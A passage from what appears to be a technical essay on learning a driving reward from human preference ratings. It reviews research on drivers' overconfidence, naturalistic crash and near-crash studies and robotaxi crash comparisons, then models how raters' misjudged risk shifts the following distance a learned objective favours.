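Most drivers can be safer than the mean, though not safer than the median, because a few drivers have many of the crashes. Elvik (2013), in *Er det mulig at flertallet av førere er sikrere enn gjennomsnittsføreren?* (Norwegian for "Is it possible that most drivers are safer than the average driver?"), estimated long-run crash numbers in 11 groups of drivers. In each group, between 60 and 90% of drivers had a lower expected number of crashes than the group's mean. A majority who rate themselves safer than "the average driver", as on the seven-point scale, could therefore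 be right, but this reasoning does not apply to Svenson's participants, who had to give a rank.

Another objection does apply to ranks. *Overconfidence?* (Benoît and Dubra, 2007) describes a hypothetical population with equal numbers of low-, medium- and high-skilled drivers, whose chances of causing an accident in a given period are 4/5, 2/5 and 0. At first, no driver knows their own skill level.

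1. Everyone drives for one period, and 3/5 of them cause no accident.
2. Each accident-free driver updates their belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities. The chance of being highly skilled is (1/3 × 1) ÷ (3/5) = 5/9. The chances of medium and low skill are 1/3 and 1/9.
3. Each of these drivers is now more likely than not to be in the top third, so 60% of the population can reasonably rank themselves above average.

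Nobody in this example has made a mistake. The remaining drivers, who did cause an accident, give themselves no chance of being highly skilled, and across the population the beliefs average out to the true thirds. Benoît and Dubra (2011), in *Apparent Overconfidence*, conclude that better-than-average data alone cannot establish overconfidence. This makes a large difference for preference feedback, because if the objection explains the surveys, individual raters are uncertain about themselves but their errors cancel in a large panel, whereas otherwise the raters share a bias.

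Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2013), in *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?*, derive a limit on how many people can rate themselves highly without being overconfident as a group. Suppose a share x of a population each believe, with probability at least q, that they are in the top y. If their beliefs are right on average, at least q × x of the population is in the top y, so q × x cannot exceed y. When people are just over 50% sure of being in the top half, x can be close to 100%. When they are at least 50% sure of being in the top 30%, x cannot exceed 60%.

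Svenson's American safety group fails this test, since 82.5% put themselves in the top 30%. The replication's results are more mixed. For safety, 71% chose the top three bands on the original scale and 69% on the scale with an "average" option, both over the limit. For skill, 61% chose those bands on the original scale, barely over the limit. On the scale with an "average" option, 52% did, which rational drivers could have produced. The evidence that people overplace themselves is therefore stronger for safety than for skill.

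The test assumes that people who choose a band think they have at least a 50% chance of belonging there or higher, but they may choose it on some other basis. Benoît and Dubra describe someone unsure of their own reaction time who could reasonably pick the sixth, seventh or eighth decile, depending on whether they report their mean, median or most likely value.

The imaginary accident rates also make a clean record far more informative than it is on real roads. Elvik reproduces records for about 29,500 Connecticut drivers, 89% of whom had no crash in 1931–33. Over the next three years, the crash-free drivers averaged 0.101 crashes each, compared with 0.114 for all drivers. A driver with a clean record could therefore expect about 11% fewer crashes than average. Drivers know more about themselves than their crash history, but it is hard to see how crash-free years alone could justify 70% of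 people ranking themselves in the top 30%.

Some researchers have tried to answer the objection with better data. Merkle and Weber (2011), in *True overconfidence*, asked people for their complete set of beliefs about where they ranked instead of a single rank. These beliefs were inconsistent with rational updating, and people still placed themselves too high. In the 2013 experiments, Benoît and colleagues asked people to choose between two ways of winning $10: scoring in the top 30% on a quiz, or drawing a blue chip from a bag in which half the chips were blue. Someone who prefers the quiz apparently thinks they have at least a 50% chance of scoring in the top 30%. Both experiments found overplacement, though not on every test.

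However, people may choose the quiz simply because they like to bet on themselves. Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli (2020), in *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters*, found that this preference for control led participants to report beliefs about themselves 18% higher than their true ones. Some overplacement probably remains after accounting for these problems, but it is likely smaller than Svenson's percentages suggest, and logic quizzes are a poor guide to its size in driving.

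### Different ideas of good driving

Drivers may also disagree about what counts as good driving. If one person values courtesy and another values quick overtaking, each can be the better driver by their own standard. Roy and Liersch (2013) tested this in *I am a better driver than you think*, which reports four experiments with more than 600 students in San Diego. The students rated their driving from 0 (worse than everyone) to 100 (better than everyone) and then guessed how others would rate them.

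In the first experiment, the students gave themselves 70 on average and expected 65 from others. They also ranked seven skills by importance, once for themselves and once as they thought other people would. They gave themselves 81 on the skill they considered most important and 63 on the least important. When the researchers reordered the same ratings by how the students thought others would rank the skills, the gap shrank to 76 against 72. People apparently value the skills they think they are good at, or work on the skills they value.

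Another experiment used a ten-point description of good driving from the US National Safety Council. Students who only read it still expected others to rate them 5 points lower. The difference was 1.3 points among students told to apply it. Developers who give raters a written standard should therefore probably tell them to judge by it, since people may read a standard but keep using their own.

Different definitions do not explain the whole effect. Students who applied the Council's description still put themselves at 69, not significantly below the control group's 72. In the last experiment, 44 of 80 students expected others to rate them lower than they rated themselves, but only 20 of those 44 thought that their own rating alone was correct. This is mildly encouraging, because people who accept that others could be right may be willing to be corrected. But the students still expected others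 to rate them above average, so expecting disagreement did not lead them to see themselves as average.

### Checking self-ratings against driving and crashes

*A Survey on Overconfidence, Insurance and Self-Assessment Training Programs* (Sandroni and Squintani, 2004) collects studies that measured driving as well as drivers' opinions of it. Groeger and Grande had a driving instructor assess over 100 experienced British drivers, and Hall and West used the same method with 805 learners. In both studies, the drivers rated themselves higher than the instructor did. These comparisons address overestimation directly, but they depend on the driver and the instructor using the rating scale in the same way. Walton and McKeown used a more objective standard, comparing 113 drivers' reports of their average speed with their actual speed, and again found evidence of overconfidence.

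Crash records would be a better check, but few researchers have used them. Marottoli and Richardson compared the self-ratings of drivers aged 77 and over with about six years of their accidents and violations, and Sandroni and Squintani count the result as further evidence of overconfidence. Elvik complains that none of the surveys in which most drivers called themselves safer than average collected crash data on the same people. The review in *Self-Perception and the Relation to Actual Driving Abilities* reports that older drivers' confidence does not seem to predict their driving performance.

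Drivers may know something about their own safety even if their self-ratings show no clear link to their crash records, because crashes depend heavily on chance. Connecticut drivers with one crash in the first three years averaged 0.199 crashes in the next three, about twice the rate of crash-free drivers. Most of the drivers with one crash still had no further crash. Even drivers who knew their exact risk would often seem wrong about it over a few years, so a convincing test needs thousands of drivers.

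The same randomness makes it hard for drivers to learn how safe they are, and so does forgetting. Sandroni and Squintani cite an estimate that drivers forget nearly a third of their accidents each year and about 80% of near-accidents within two weeks. *Drivers' ratings of different components of their own driving skill* (Horswill, Waylen and Tofield, 2004) reports a greater illusion of superiority for skills related to accident involvement, so drivers may most overrate the skills that matter most for safety.

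Novice drivers often misjudge themselves the most. *Analysis of coping capacities and cognitive biases of novice drivers* contrasts their high opinion of themselves with their high crash rates. But it also cites a study in which inexperienced student drivers underrated their own skill, while experienced students overrated theirs. Benoît and Dubra note that people commonly rank themselves below average on tasks they find difficult. Self-doubt could therefore push ratings towards too much caution in conditions such as ice or heavy snow. The surveys provide little evidence on this because their questions are about driving in general.

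### Training improves driving more than self-knowledge

Police drivers are a good test of whether training corrects people's view of themselves, because their training is long and demanding. In a study comparing expert and novice police drivers, the experts rated themselves above equally qualified drivers by about as much as the novices did. The groups differed by only 0.03 standard deviations. The researchers had expected the experts to have fewer illusions, since experts monitor their own performance more closely. Developers may therefore not be able to avoid much of the problem by hiring trained raters.

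Training seems to change behaviour. In a simulator, 54 police-trained drivers crossed the middle of the road at unsafe places less often than 56 drivers without that training, and slowed down more for pedestrians at the roadside. The police drivers may have chosen the job because they were already careful, so training may not explain all of the difference. Still, a driver can be safer than most people and just as prone to overrate themselves against their peers.

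Interviews suggest how expert drivers maintain a flattering view of their own driving. In *Making sense of invulnerability at work*, Dorn and Brown (2003) interviewed 54 police drivers about their training and accidents. The officers described themselves as highly alert to hazards created by other road users and played down their own part in what went wrong. Taxi drivers seem similar. Sandroni and Squintani cite a Sydney study in which tired taxi drivers had more accidents, yet the drivers were too optimistic about how safely they could drive while tired.

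Raters of automated driving judge someone else's conduct, and experts could do this well even if they overrate their own driving. The evidence on this is thin and not very encouraging. Austers, Reņģe and Šķilters (2015) asked driving-school instructors and ordinary drivers to judge the accident risk of various traffic violations, and found the instructors only slightly better. A licence to teach driving therefore does not guarantee accurate beliefs about crashes, which matters for anyone planning to use expert labels. Experts may do better with written criteria, since they can then rely less on their own sense of danger.

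### From rating oneself to rating a machine

In all of these studies, people judged human drivers. No study measured both how people rated their own driving and how they compared clips of an automated car, so any effect of self-ratings on a learned driving objective is an inference, which could go in either direction.

A confident rater may imagine being at the wheel and decide that a tight gap is manageable. Sandroni and Squintani quote a Swedish researcher, Gregersen, who argued that drivers see a dangerous situation as less dangerous if they believe they can handle it. *Understanding the social context of fatal road traffic collisions among young people*, which draws on coroners' records, includes an extreme case. A driver who had been racing another car told police that he had followed two or three car lengths behind it at about 80 mph and had not considered this unsafe. If the cars were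 4.5 metres long, his headway was about 0.3 seconds. But he had a reason to defend his driving, because he was speaking to police after a fatal crash, and a single case from a set of fatal collisions cannot show how common the belief is.

The motorway clips show roughly how much such confidence might matter. The accurate, careful rater chose the close-following clip A 27% of the time, because the expected loss from a crash was two units and the time saved was worth one. If the rater imagines driving and believes that personal skill cuts the chance of a crash by 20%, the loss the rater expects falls to 1.6 units, and the rater chooses A 35% of the time. The rater would have to believe that skill halves the risk to choose the two clips equally often. Mild overconfidence would therefore make the learned objective somewhat more tolerant of short gaps, but would not reverse this preference by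 itself.

The other possibility is that people who trust their own driving distrust everyone else's, including a machine's. A rater who thought the software twice as likely to crash as it was would count a loss of four units and choose A only about 5% of the time. This would push the car towards too much caution, but only if the distrust grew as the gap shrank. A rater who feared the software might fail at any moment, whatever the gap, would add the same worry to both clips, which would cancel out in the Bradley–Terry model.

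People do not seem to think as badly of other drivers as this account requires. Sandroni and Squintani describe a survey by McKenna and colleagues in which drivers rated themselves and the average driver on separate scales. The drivers rated the average driver above the midpoint and themselves higher. In *Beliefs about overconfidence* (2011), an experiment that did not concern driving, participants on average overestimated other people's abilities as well as their own. If people also overestimate the abilities of driving software, their ratings will err towards too much risk.

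People may judge driving software differently because a passenger has no control over it. McKenna found support for an illusion of control, in which people feel safer when the outcome seems to depend on them. Someone could therefore be relaxed about a 20-metre gap when driving but frightened by the same gap as a passenger, even if they don't think other drivers are bad. A developer can't avoid this problem by making the car drive like the rater, because people often fail to recognise their own driving style.

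A developer could test both accounts fairly easily. Raters would first estimate how quickly they can brake and then take a braking test, to measure how much they overestimate themselves. They would then compare the same pairs of clips twice, once imagining themselves driving and once as passengers in an automated car. If overconfidence makes tight gaps look manageable, the raters who most overestimate their braking should choose the shorter gap more often, especially when they imagine driving. If loss of control matters more, most raters should prefer longer gaps as passengers, however accurately they estimated their braking.

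## Crash and near-crash records as a check on judgement

A braking test can show that a rater is overconfident, but not how often the gaps the rater approves end in a crash. Police crash reports can't show that either, because they leave out everyone who did the same thing without crashing. Klauer, Sudweeks and colleagues (2006), in *How Risky Is It?*, give the example of speeding, which contributes to 30% of fatal crashes in the United States. If 30% of drivers are speeding at any given time, that figure is no evidence that speeding is dangerous. Close following raises the same problem. According to the Road Safety Knowledge Centre's *Development and pilot of a business travel focused intervention*, British collision records don't accurately show how much it contributes to collisions, and up to 94.8% of drivers leave too little headway.

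### A year in a hundred cars

Naturalistic driving studies record ordinary driving as well as crashes. Researchers fit cameras and sensors to volunteers' cars and give the drivers no special instructions. The 100-Car Study was the first to do this on a large scale. *An Overview of the 100-Car Naturalistic Study and Findings*, by Neale, Dingus and colleagues, describes 241 drivers, of whom 109 were main drivers and 132 were relatives and friends who sometimes borrowed the cars. They drove about 2 million miles around Washington, DC, over 12 to 13 months. Each car had five cameras that ran continuously, one of them pointed at the driver's face, and radar behind the number plates that measured the distance to other vehicles.

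Software searched almost 43,000 hours of data for signs of trouble, such as hard swerves, and trained reviewers watched the flagged moments. They found 82 crashes, 761 near-crashes and 8,295 "incidents", which required a milder evasive manoeuvre. A crash meant any contact that measurably transferred energy, so hitting a kerb could count. Complete data existed for 69 of the crashes, and the police had recorded only 12 of those.

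Reviewers also coded thousands of uneventful stretches of driving for comparison. Drivers were drowsy in 47 of 376 crashes and near-crashes, which is odds of 47 to 329, or 0.143. They were drowsy in 174 of 4,033 ordinary stretches, which is odds of 0.045. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 3.2. Because crashes are rare, this is roughly the factor by which drowsiness multiplies the risk, provided that nothing else differs. Klauer and colleagues then adjusted for the other behaviours they had coded:

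| Behaviour | Adjusted odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Drowsiness | 2.9 | 2.0–4.3 |
| Inappropriate speed | 2.9 | 1.7–4.8 |
| Aggressive driving | 2.1 | 1.3–3.4 |
| Eyes off the road for more than 2 seconds | 1.9 | 1.4–2.5 |
| Close proximity to another vehicle | 0.4 | 0.3–0.6 |

### An odds ratio that makes close following look safe

Klauer and colleagues reject the literal reading of the last row, that driving close to another vehicle cuts the risk by more than half. Traffic around Washington is dense, so drivers are often close to each other when nothing goes wrong, and they may pay more attention in dense traffic. The people who followed closely may also have been more skilful. The category mixes following with cutting in, and the analysis did not control for road type, time of day or weather.

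A developer who used these records as an outcome signal without accounting for traffic density would teach the car to follow other vehicles more closely. Crash data, like lay comparisons, can therefore produce an objective that allows too much risk, though for a different reason.

The larger successor, the second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2), did not settle the matter. It followed more than 3,500 drivers at six American sites for over 35 million miles. Virginia Tech's *Researchers determine driver risks using large-scale, crash-only naturalistic database* (2016) describes an analysis of 905 crashes that caused injury or property damage, which were enough to study without adding near-crashes. Following too closely was rare or absent in those crashes. But QUT (2017), an Australian university, reports that its researchers conclusively linked tailgating with rear-end crashes. They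 monitored places in Queensland where many such crashes happen, and at some of them 44% of drivers followed less than a second behind the vehicle ahead. Dense traffic could cause both the short gaps and the crashes, so the Queensland link may be confounded in the opposite direction.

Odds ratios also depend heavily on how researchers categorise behaviour. The SHRP 2 analysis found that speeding multiplied crash risk by about 13. Young's *Adjusted Crash Odds Ratio Estimates of Driver Behavior Errors* concluded that this figure merged two behaviours. After separating them and removing drivers who were also impaired, distracted or making other errors, Young obtained odds ratios of 5.4 for exceeding the speed limit and 71.5 for driving within the limit but too fast for the conditions. The second category depends on a reviewer's opinion of what was safe, and a reviewer who has just watched a crash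 may be quicker to call the speed unsafe, which would inflate the 71.5.

### Why short gaps usually work

Records of rear-end conflicts show more directly what happens when the lead vehicle brakes. In *Analyses of Rear-End Crashes and Near-Crashes*, Lee, Llaneras and colleagues (2007) examined the 100-Car Study's 15 crashes and 380 near-crashes with a vehicle ahead. They concluded that most drivers in near-crashes and incidents were not necessarily following too closely, because about 90% had a time to collision of at least 2 seconds when the lead vehicle began to brake.

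That is weak support, because time to collision does not capture close following at similar speeds. A quarter of the drivers had a headway of less than 1 second, although the average time to brake was 1.3 seconds in near-crashes and 1.0 second in incidents. If both cars had braked equally hard, many of these drivers would have hit the car ahead.

Drivers in near-crashes escaped mostly by braking harder than the leader. Leaders seldom braked harder than 0.55 g (5.4 metres per second squared), while the median driver in a near-crash reached 0.74 g (7.3 metres per second squared). In the milder incidents, drivers who were looking away when the leader braked took about 0.6 seconds longer to respond. The next table applies these figures to the motorway clips, where both cars travel at 90 km/h. It assumes the follower brakes at 0.74 g and both cars brake steadily.

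| Follower's attention | Headway needed if the leader brakes at 0.55 g | Headway needed if the leader brakes at 0.74 g |
|---|---|---|
| Looking ahead, responds in 1.3 s | 0.7 s | 1.3 s |
| Looking away, responds in 1.9 s | 1.3 s | 1.9 s |

The 2-second gap in clip B is enough in all four cases, while the 0.8-second gap in clip A is enough only in the case drivers meet most often. A driver can follow at 0.8 seconds for years without trouble as long as the vehicle ahead never brakes while the driver is glancing away.

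The crashes fit this account. Neale and colleagues report inattention in 13 of 14 crashes into a lead vehicle and in 68% of the near-crashes. Lee and colleagues, using a different classification, report it in 87% of the crashes and 42% of the near-crashes. In their data, about 64% of drivers who crashed had looked away for more than 2 seconds, compared with about 15% of those in near-crashes. However, Klauer, Dingus and colleagues (2006) found in *The Impact of Driver Inattention on Near-Crash/Crash Risk* that brief glances to scan the surroundings lowered the risk.

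Human crash rates at short headways may therefore exaggerate the danger for an automated car whose sensors watch the road continuously, and an objective fitted to those rates would be too cautious. But reliable sensing doesn't help much if the lead vehicle brakes unusually hard or the automated car's own brakes are worse. Rear-end crashes also happen outside steady following. In 16 of the 27 rear-end crashes, including those in which someone hit the volunteer's car from behind, the lead vehicle had already stopped. Developers would learn little about how raters judge that situation from clips of moving motorway traffic.

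### Drivers with unusually many crashes

Crashes were unevenly spread across drivers in the 100-Car Study. About 7% of drivers had three or four crashes in the year, while a similar share had no crash, near-crash or incident. Klauer and colleagues report in *How Risky Is It?* that the 13 drivers with the highest event rates averaged 219.5 events per 10,000 miles, while the 13 with the lowest averaged 2.1.

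The high-risk drivers were drowsy in 6.1% of their ordinary driving, compared with 2.8% for the low-risk drivers, and wore seat belts less often. But they were not close to another vehicle more often (18.2% of the time, compared with 19.5%). Choosing raters with clean records might therefore not produce a panel that keeps longer gaps.

A later analysis, *Comparing Real-World Behaviors of Drivers With High versus Low Rates of Crashes* (Klauer, Dingus and colleagues, 2009), left out the milder incidents. It reports 1,438 crashes and near-crashes per million miles among unsafe drivers and 195 among safe ones. The unsafe drivers were younger and less experienced, and even in normal driving they braked, turned and swerved hard more often. Unlike the earlier analysis, this one found that unsafe drivers were close to other vehicles far more often. However, the researchers recorded such behaviour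 for each event, and unsafe drivers had more events by definition, which may explain part of the disagreement.

### What a thousand quiet episodes can show

The 2009 report also suggests that drivers who have not crashed may not see their habits as risky. A clean record is weak evidence that a habit is safe, as a short calculation shows. Suppose each episode of tailgating carries the same independent risk p of a crash.

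1. The chance of getting through n episodes without a crash is (1 − p)ⁿ.
2. The largest risk still compatible with a clean record, at the usual 95% level, is the one that makes this chance 5%.
3. Taking logarithms, n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

After 1,000 uneventful episodes, a driver can conclude only that the risk is below 0.3% per episode. This does not rule out a dangerous habit, since someone who tailgated 450 times a year at a risk of 0.3% would crash more than once a year on average.

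Even a perfectly rational driver would learn little about risk from uneventful driving. Suppose a driver thinks the risk per episode is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. The chance of 1,000 uneventful episodes in a row is about 90% at the higher risk and 99% at the lower, so after such a run the driver should move only from 50:50 to about 52:48 in favour of the lower risk. Ruling out a risk of 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 uneventful episodes. A rater who has watched 500 uneventful clips has even less evidence than this driver.

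The 100-Car counts show roughly how slowly drivers get feedback from crashes on real roads. Drivers hit the vehicle ahead 15 times in about 2 million miles, or once per 133,000 miles. At 12,000 miles a year, a driver would have one such crash every 11 years. The police recorded only four of the 15, or one per driver about every 40 years. The sample also had a larger share of young drivers than the general population.

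Near-crashes provide faster feedback. At the rate in the study, the same driver would have two or three with a lead vehicle each year. But drivers soon forget most near-crashes, and in all the ones they remember, they avoided a crash, which they could easily credit to skill.

Experience also does little to correct unfounded fear. Someone who is afraid of merging but has done it safely 100 times can rule out only a risk above 3% per merge, and someone who avoids merging learns nothing about its risk. Uneventful driving therefore leaves both excessive risk-taking and excessive caution largely uncorrected.

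### Near-crashes as a substitute for crashes

Researchers also have too few crashes to study, so they often add near-crashes, which are roughly 10 to 15 times as common. *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes* (Guo, Klauer and colleagues, 2010), published by the US road-safety agency NHTSA, examines whether this is valid and sets two conditions. The two kinds of event must have the same or similar causes, and their frequencies must rise and fall together.

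In the 100-Car data, every contributing factor found in crashes also appeared in near-crashes, and each additional near-crash a driver had was associated with 1.23 times as many crashes. A driver with five more near-crashes than another would be expected to have nearly three times as many crashes. The study could not compare causes directly, so it relied on how often the same factors appeared in both kinds of event.

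Adding near-crashes narrowed the uncertainty but always made the odds ratios smaller than those from crashes alone. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose drivers are looking away in 100 of 1,000 ordinary stretches:

| | Looking away | Looking ahead | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stretches | 100 | 900 | – |
| Crashes | 10 | 10 | 9.0 |
| Near-crashes | 50 | 150 | 3.0 |
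| Crashes and near-crashes together | 60 | 160 | 3.4 |

Drivers who look away have one crash for every five near-crashes, while drivers who look ahead have one for every fifteen. Pooling crashes with near-crashes therefore understates how much looking away raises the risk of a crash. The odds ratio would stay at 9.0 only if the ratio of crashes to near-crashes were the same for both groups.

Something like this probably happens on the road, because a near-crash requires someone to react in time. In conflicts with a lead vehicle, drivers reacted in 5 of 14 crashes and in all 377 near-crashes. Guo and colleagues conclude that an odds ratio from pooled crash and near-crash data is a lower bound, so a factor that looks dangerous in those data is at least as dangerous as they suggest. A developer who treated the pooled figures as exact would penalise dangerous behaviour too lightly and allow too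 much risk.

This reassurance may not extend to following distance, which depends strongly on traffic density. The link between crash and near-crash counts was much weaker across levels of traffic density than across weather, lighting or age groups.

Near-crash counts can also rank people wrongly. Seacrist, Douglas and colleagues (2020), in *Near crash characteristics among risky drivers using the SHRP2 naturalistic driving study*, compared four age groups:

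| Age | At-fault near-crashes per million miles | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 16–19 | 185.2 | 23.5 |
| 20–24 | 156.8 | 17.9 |
| 35–54 | 103.2 | 3.9 |
| 70 and over | 73.0 | 23.1 |

The oldest drivers have the lowest rate of near-crashes, but their crash rate is about six times that of drivers aged 35 to 54. They get into fewer emergencies and avoid a crash in a smaller share of them. Near-crash counts could similarly mislead when comparing an automated car with human drivers. A car that reacts much faster than a person may turn more potential crashes into near-crashes, or brake so early that neither occurs. A low near-crash count could also mean that the car failed to react when it should have.

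Time to collision has similar limits. Lee and colleagues found that it was much the same in crashes and near-crashes but different in incidents, so it helps identify serious conflicts but doesn't show which will end in contact. Seacrist and colleagues found that drivers in near-crashes had more time left when they braked than drivers in crashes, but the comparison included only 23 crashes, all with a distracted driver who still reacted. In an earlier analysis of the 100-Car data, neither time to collision nor acceleration distinguished incidents, which are less severe than near-crashes, from ordinary driving.

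Time to collision also does not reflect how bad a collision would be. It is 2 seconds both for a car closing at 5 metres per second from 10 metres away and for one closing at 25 metres per second from 50 metres away. An objective that rewards only a longer time to collision would give both cases the same score.

### Driverless fleets against human drivers

Driverless fleets can collect far more miles than volunteers can. In 2025, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at the robotaxi company Waymo compared its crash rates with those of human drivers in similar vehicles on similar roads in the same areas. The data covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to the end of January that year. Waymo had significantly lower rates of crashes with any reported injury, with an airbag deployment, and with a suspected serious injury or death. Its rate of injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections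 was 96% lower (95% interval 87 to 99%).

The size of such a benefit depends on the human benchmark. Human crash rates come largely from police reports, which miss many crashes, whereas a federal order requires robotaxi companies to report even minor ones. Without a correction, people look safer than they are, but too large a correction would exaggerate the fleet's advantage. The benchmark also includes drunk and exhausted drivers and cars without modern safety systems, so a fleet can beat it without being safer than an alert driver in a new car, who may be a fairer comparison for someone deciding whether to take a robotaxi. The researchers' employer stands to gain from a favourable result, although the crash reports are public.

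A fleet's overall crash rate, even if undisputed, is weak evidence of how safely it performs a single manoeuvre. Suppose human drivers would have 100 crashes over some distance, two of them while merging into short gaps. A fleet covers the same distance with 20 crashes, four of them in such merges. The fleet has 80% fewer crashes overall, so the total gives the developer no reason to examine merging, yet its merging could be twice as dangerous as people's. Four crashes are too few to tell, because a fleet that merged as safely as people, with two crashes expected, would still have four or more about 14% of the time.

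To learn how following distance affects crash risk, a developer would need to know how many times the automated car hit the vehicle ahead and how long it had spent at each headway in similar traffic. Crashes in which someone else hit the automated car from behind belong in the fleet's total but provide little evidence about the gap in front. A fleet has one advantage over the 100-Car Study because its operator can vary headway at random within a range already thought safe. This would remove the link between short gaps and heavy traffic that made close following look protective.

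### Missing crashes and late answers

Crash counts also depend on which crashes get reported. *100-car Naturalistic Driving Study tracks drivers for a year*, from Virginia Tech, estimates that people may have over five times as many crashes as the police record. The unrecorded crashes are mostly minor, so their absence affects a study of rear-end bumps far more than a study of deaths. Naturalistic studies capture these minor crashes but include few serious ones. Only five of the 69 fully recorded crashes in the 100-Car Study involved a police-reported airbag deployment or injury, too few to show which habits cause serious harm.

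Fatal crash rates take the longest to measure. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so by the 3/n rule a fleet would need to drive more than 250 million miles without a death to show that it does better. A thousand cars each driving 50,000 miles a year would need at least five years. If the developer shortened the following distance in a software update during the fourth year, most of those miles would have been driven before the update, when the cars kept longer gaps.

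## Theory: how a rater's mistaken beliefs enter the learned reward

Crash records take years to correct a rater's beliefs about risk, and in the meantime those beliefs shape the reward model. A short calculation shows how much harm they can do. Suppose that the chance of hitting the car ahead, over some fixed amount of driving, falls as the headway h grows:

p(h) = p₀e^(−kh)

Here p₀ is the chance of a crash at zero headway, and k sets how fast that chance falls as headway grows. A crash carries a penalty of c units, and each second of headway carries a penalty of b units for lost time and cars cutting in. The illustrative values are p₀ = 0.003, k = 2 per second, c = 10,000 and b = 1.

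### How far a mistaken rater moves the headway

1. At headway h, the expected cost is cp₀e^(−kh) + bh.
2. A slightly longer headway cuts the crash term at a rate of ckp₀e^(−kh) per second and adds b per second. The cost is lowest where these two rates are equal.
3. Solving for h gives the best headway, h* = (1/k) ln(ckp₀/b). With the figures above this is ½ ln 60, or 2.05 seconds.
4. A rater who perceives only a fraction α of the true risk puts αp₀ in place of p₀, and so wants a headway shorter by (1/k) ln(1/α).

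If α is above 1, the rater exaggerates the risk and wants a longer headway.

| Fraction of true risk perceived (α) | Headway wanted | Change | True chance of a crash | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 s | 1.15 s shorter | 1 in 2,000 | 3.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.70 s | 0.35 s shorter | 1 in 10,000 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 2.05 s | – | 1 in 20,000 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.39 s | 0.35 s longer | 1 in 40,000 | 0.10 |
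| 10 | 3.20 s | 1.15 s longer | 1 in 200,000 | 0.70 |

The change in headway depends only on α and k, not on how bad a crash is or how much the rater values time. If k were 1 instead of 2, every change would double. Large errors towards risk are worse than equally large errors towards caution, because the chance of a crash rises exponentially as the gap shrinks, while the time lost grows only in proportion to the gap.

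A single α is a simplification, because the headway a rater wants depends on how steeply they think risk falls as headway increases, not on how high they think the risk is. The simulator participants whose felt risk was level at headways above about two seconds would see no safety benefit in a longer gap, however dangerous they thought driving was overall.

### A false belief that looks like a lower crash cost

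Suppose a learner is given the true crash probabilities and models raters as knowing them too. It fits the score −ĉp(h) − bh to their comparisons by adjusting the crash penalty ĉ. The raters actually use −cαp(h) − bh. Since c and α appear only as a product, the learner finds ĉ = αc.

With α = 0.1, the learned penalty for a crash is 1,000 units instead of 10,000. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters with α = 0.1 choose a 2-second gap over a 1-second gap 34% of the time, while accurate raters with the same values choose it 92% of the time. As with the motorway clips, accurate raters with a higher risk tolerance could give the same answers, so no number of headway comparisons would reveal the mistake.

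The mistake may also spread to other manoeuvres. Suppose the same raters judge merging accurately, but the learner estimates the crash penalty from the headway data. A merge that saves one unit of time and has a 1 in 5,000 chance of a crash carries an expected loss of two units, so the car should wait. Under the learned penalty, the expected loss is only 0.2 units, so the car merges. An exaggerated fear of merging could also raise the learned crash penalty and make the car too cautious in every manoeuvre.

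Adding raters reduces random error but does not remove a bias they share, and in this example the bias soon becomes the larger of the two. Suppose the typical rater perceives half the true risk, and the headways people want have a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds. The average headway then has a random error of about 0.1 seconds with 25 raters and about 0.01 seconds with 2,500, but in both cases the bias also makes it 0.35 seconds too short.

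Opposite errors may not cancel either. If one rater perceives a tenth of the true risk and another perceives ten times the true risk, the average of the headways they want is exactly right. But a learner that averages their scores gets an α of 5.05 and a headway 0.81 seconds too long, because the second rater's scores are much larger. Fitting one Bradley–Terry model to the pooled answers does roughly the same thing when the differences in score are small, but gives the raters about equal weight when the differences are large.

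### Distortions that leave rankings unchanged

Some misjudgements don't change which clip a rater prefers. If two clips take the same time and differ only in the chance of a crash, a rater who perceives every risk as a tenth of its true size will still prefer the safer clip. The ranking can change only when risk trades off against something else, because α then shrinks the perceived risk but not the other quantity.

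Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, set out exactly when two reward functions rank all policies alike. It must be possible to turn one into the other with these operations:

- multiplying every reward by the same positive number;
- potential shaping, which adds a bonus for entering a state and takes it back when the system leaves;
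- moving reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same.

Moving reward from one outcome to another without changing the expected reward requires knowing how likely each outcome is. At a headway of one second, the rater with α = 0.1 expects a penalty of 10,000 per crash to reduce reward by 0.41 units on average, the same as a fixed penalty of 0.41 for driving at that headway. Under the true probabilities, the crash penalty reduces reward by 4.1 units on average, while the fixed penalty still reduces it by 0.41. The rater's choices are consistent with either penalty, but the two penalties lead to different driving.

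*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves a general version of this for learning from demonstrations. If the person and the learner assume different probabilities for what follows an action, nearly all the standard models of behaviour are no longer guaranteed to lead to the right policy. This means that some reward functions will mislead the learner, but not necessarily all.

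### What a rater judges

The calculation so far assumes that raters consider crashes that might have happened. The method of Christiano and colleagues makes the simpler assumption that raters add up the rewards of what happened in the clip. Under that assumption, a crash-free clip has no crash penalty, so even a perfectly informed rater would favour the shorter gap.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposes that people instead judge choices by how far each action falls short of the best one available. This measure, called regret, predicted people's preferences better than the outcome account did. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) illustrates the difference with two clips that each lose one point per step over two steps. The outcome account predicts an even split, while the regret account predicts that most people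 will choose the clip with the better actions. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to language models, arguing that people judge an unfinished attempt by imagining where it will lead.

The regret account assumes perfect driving after the clip ends. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, replace the perfect driver with whatever driver the rater imagines. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In their belief-based preference model,

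P(A preferred to B) = σ(β[S(A) − S(B)])

where β sets how consistent the rater is. S adds up the advantage of each action in the clip, which is how much better things go if the car takes that action and the imagined driver then takes over, compared with letting the imagined driver choose from the start.

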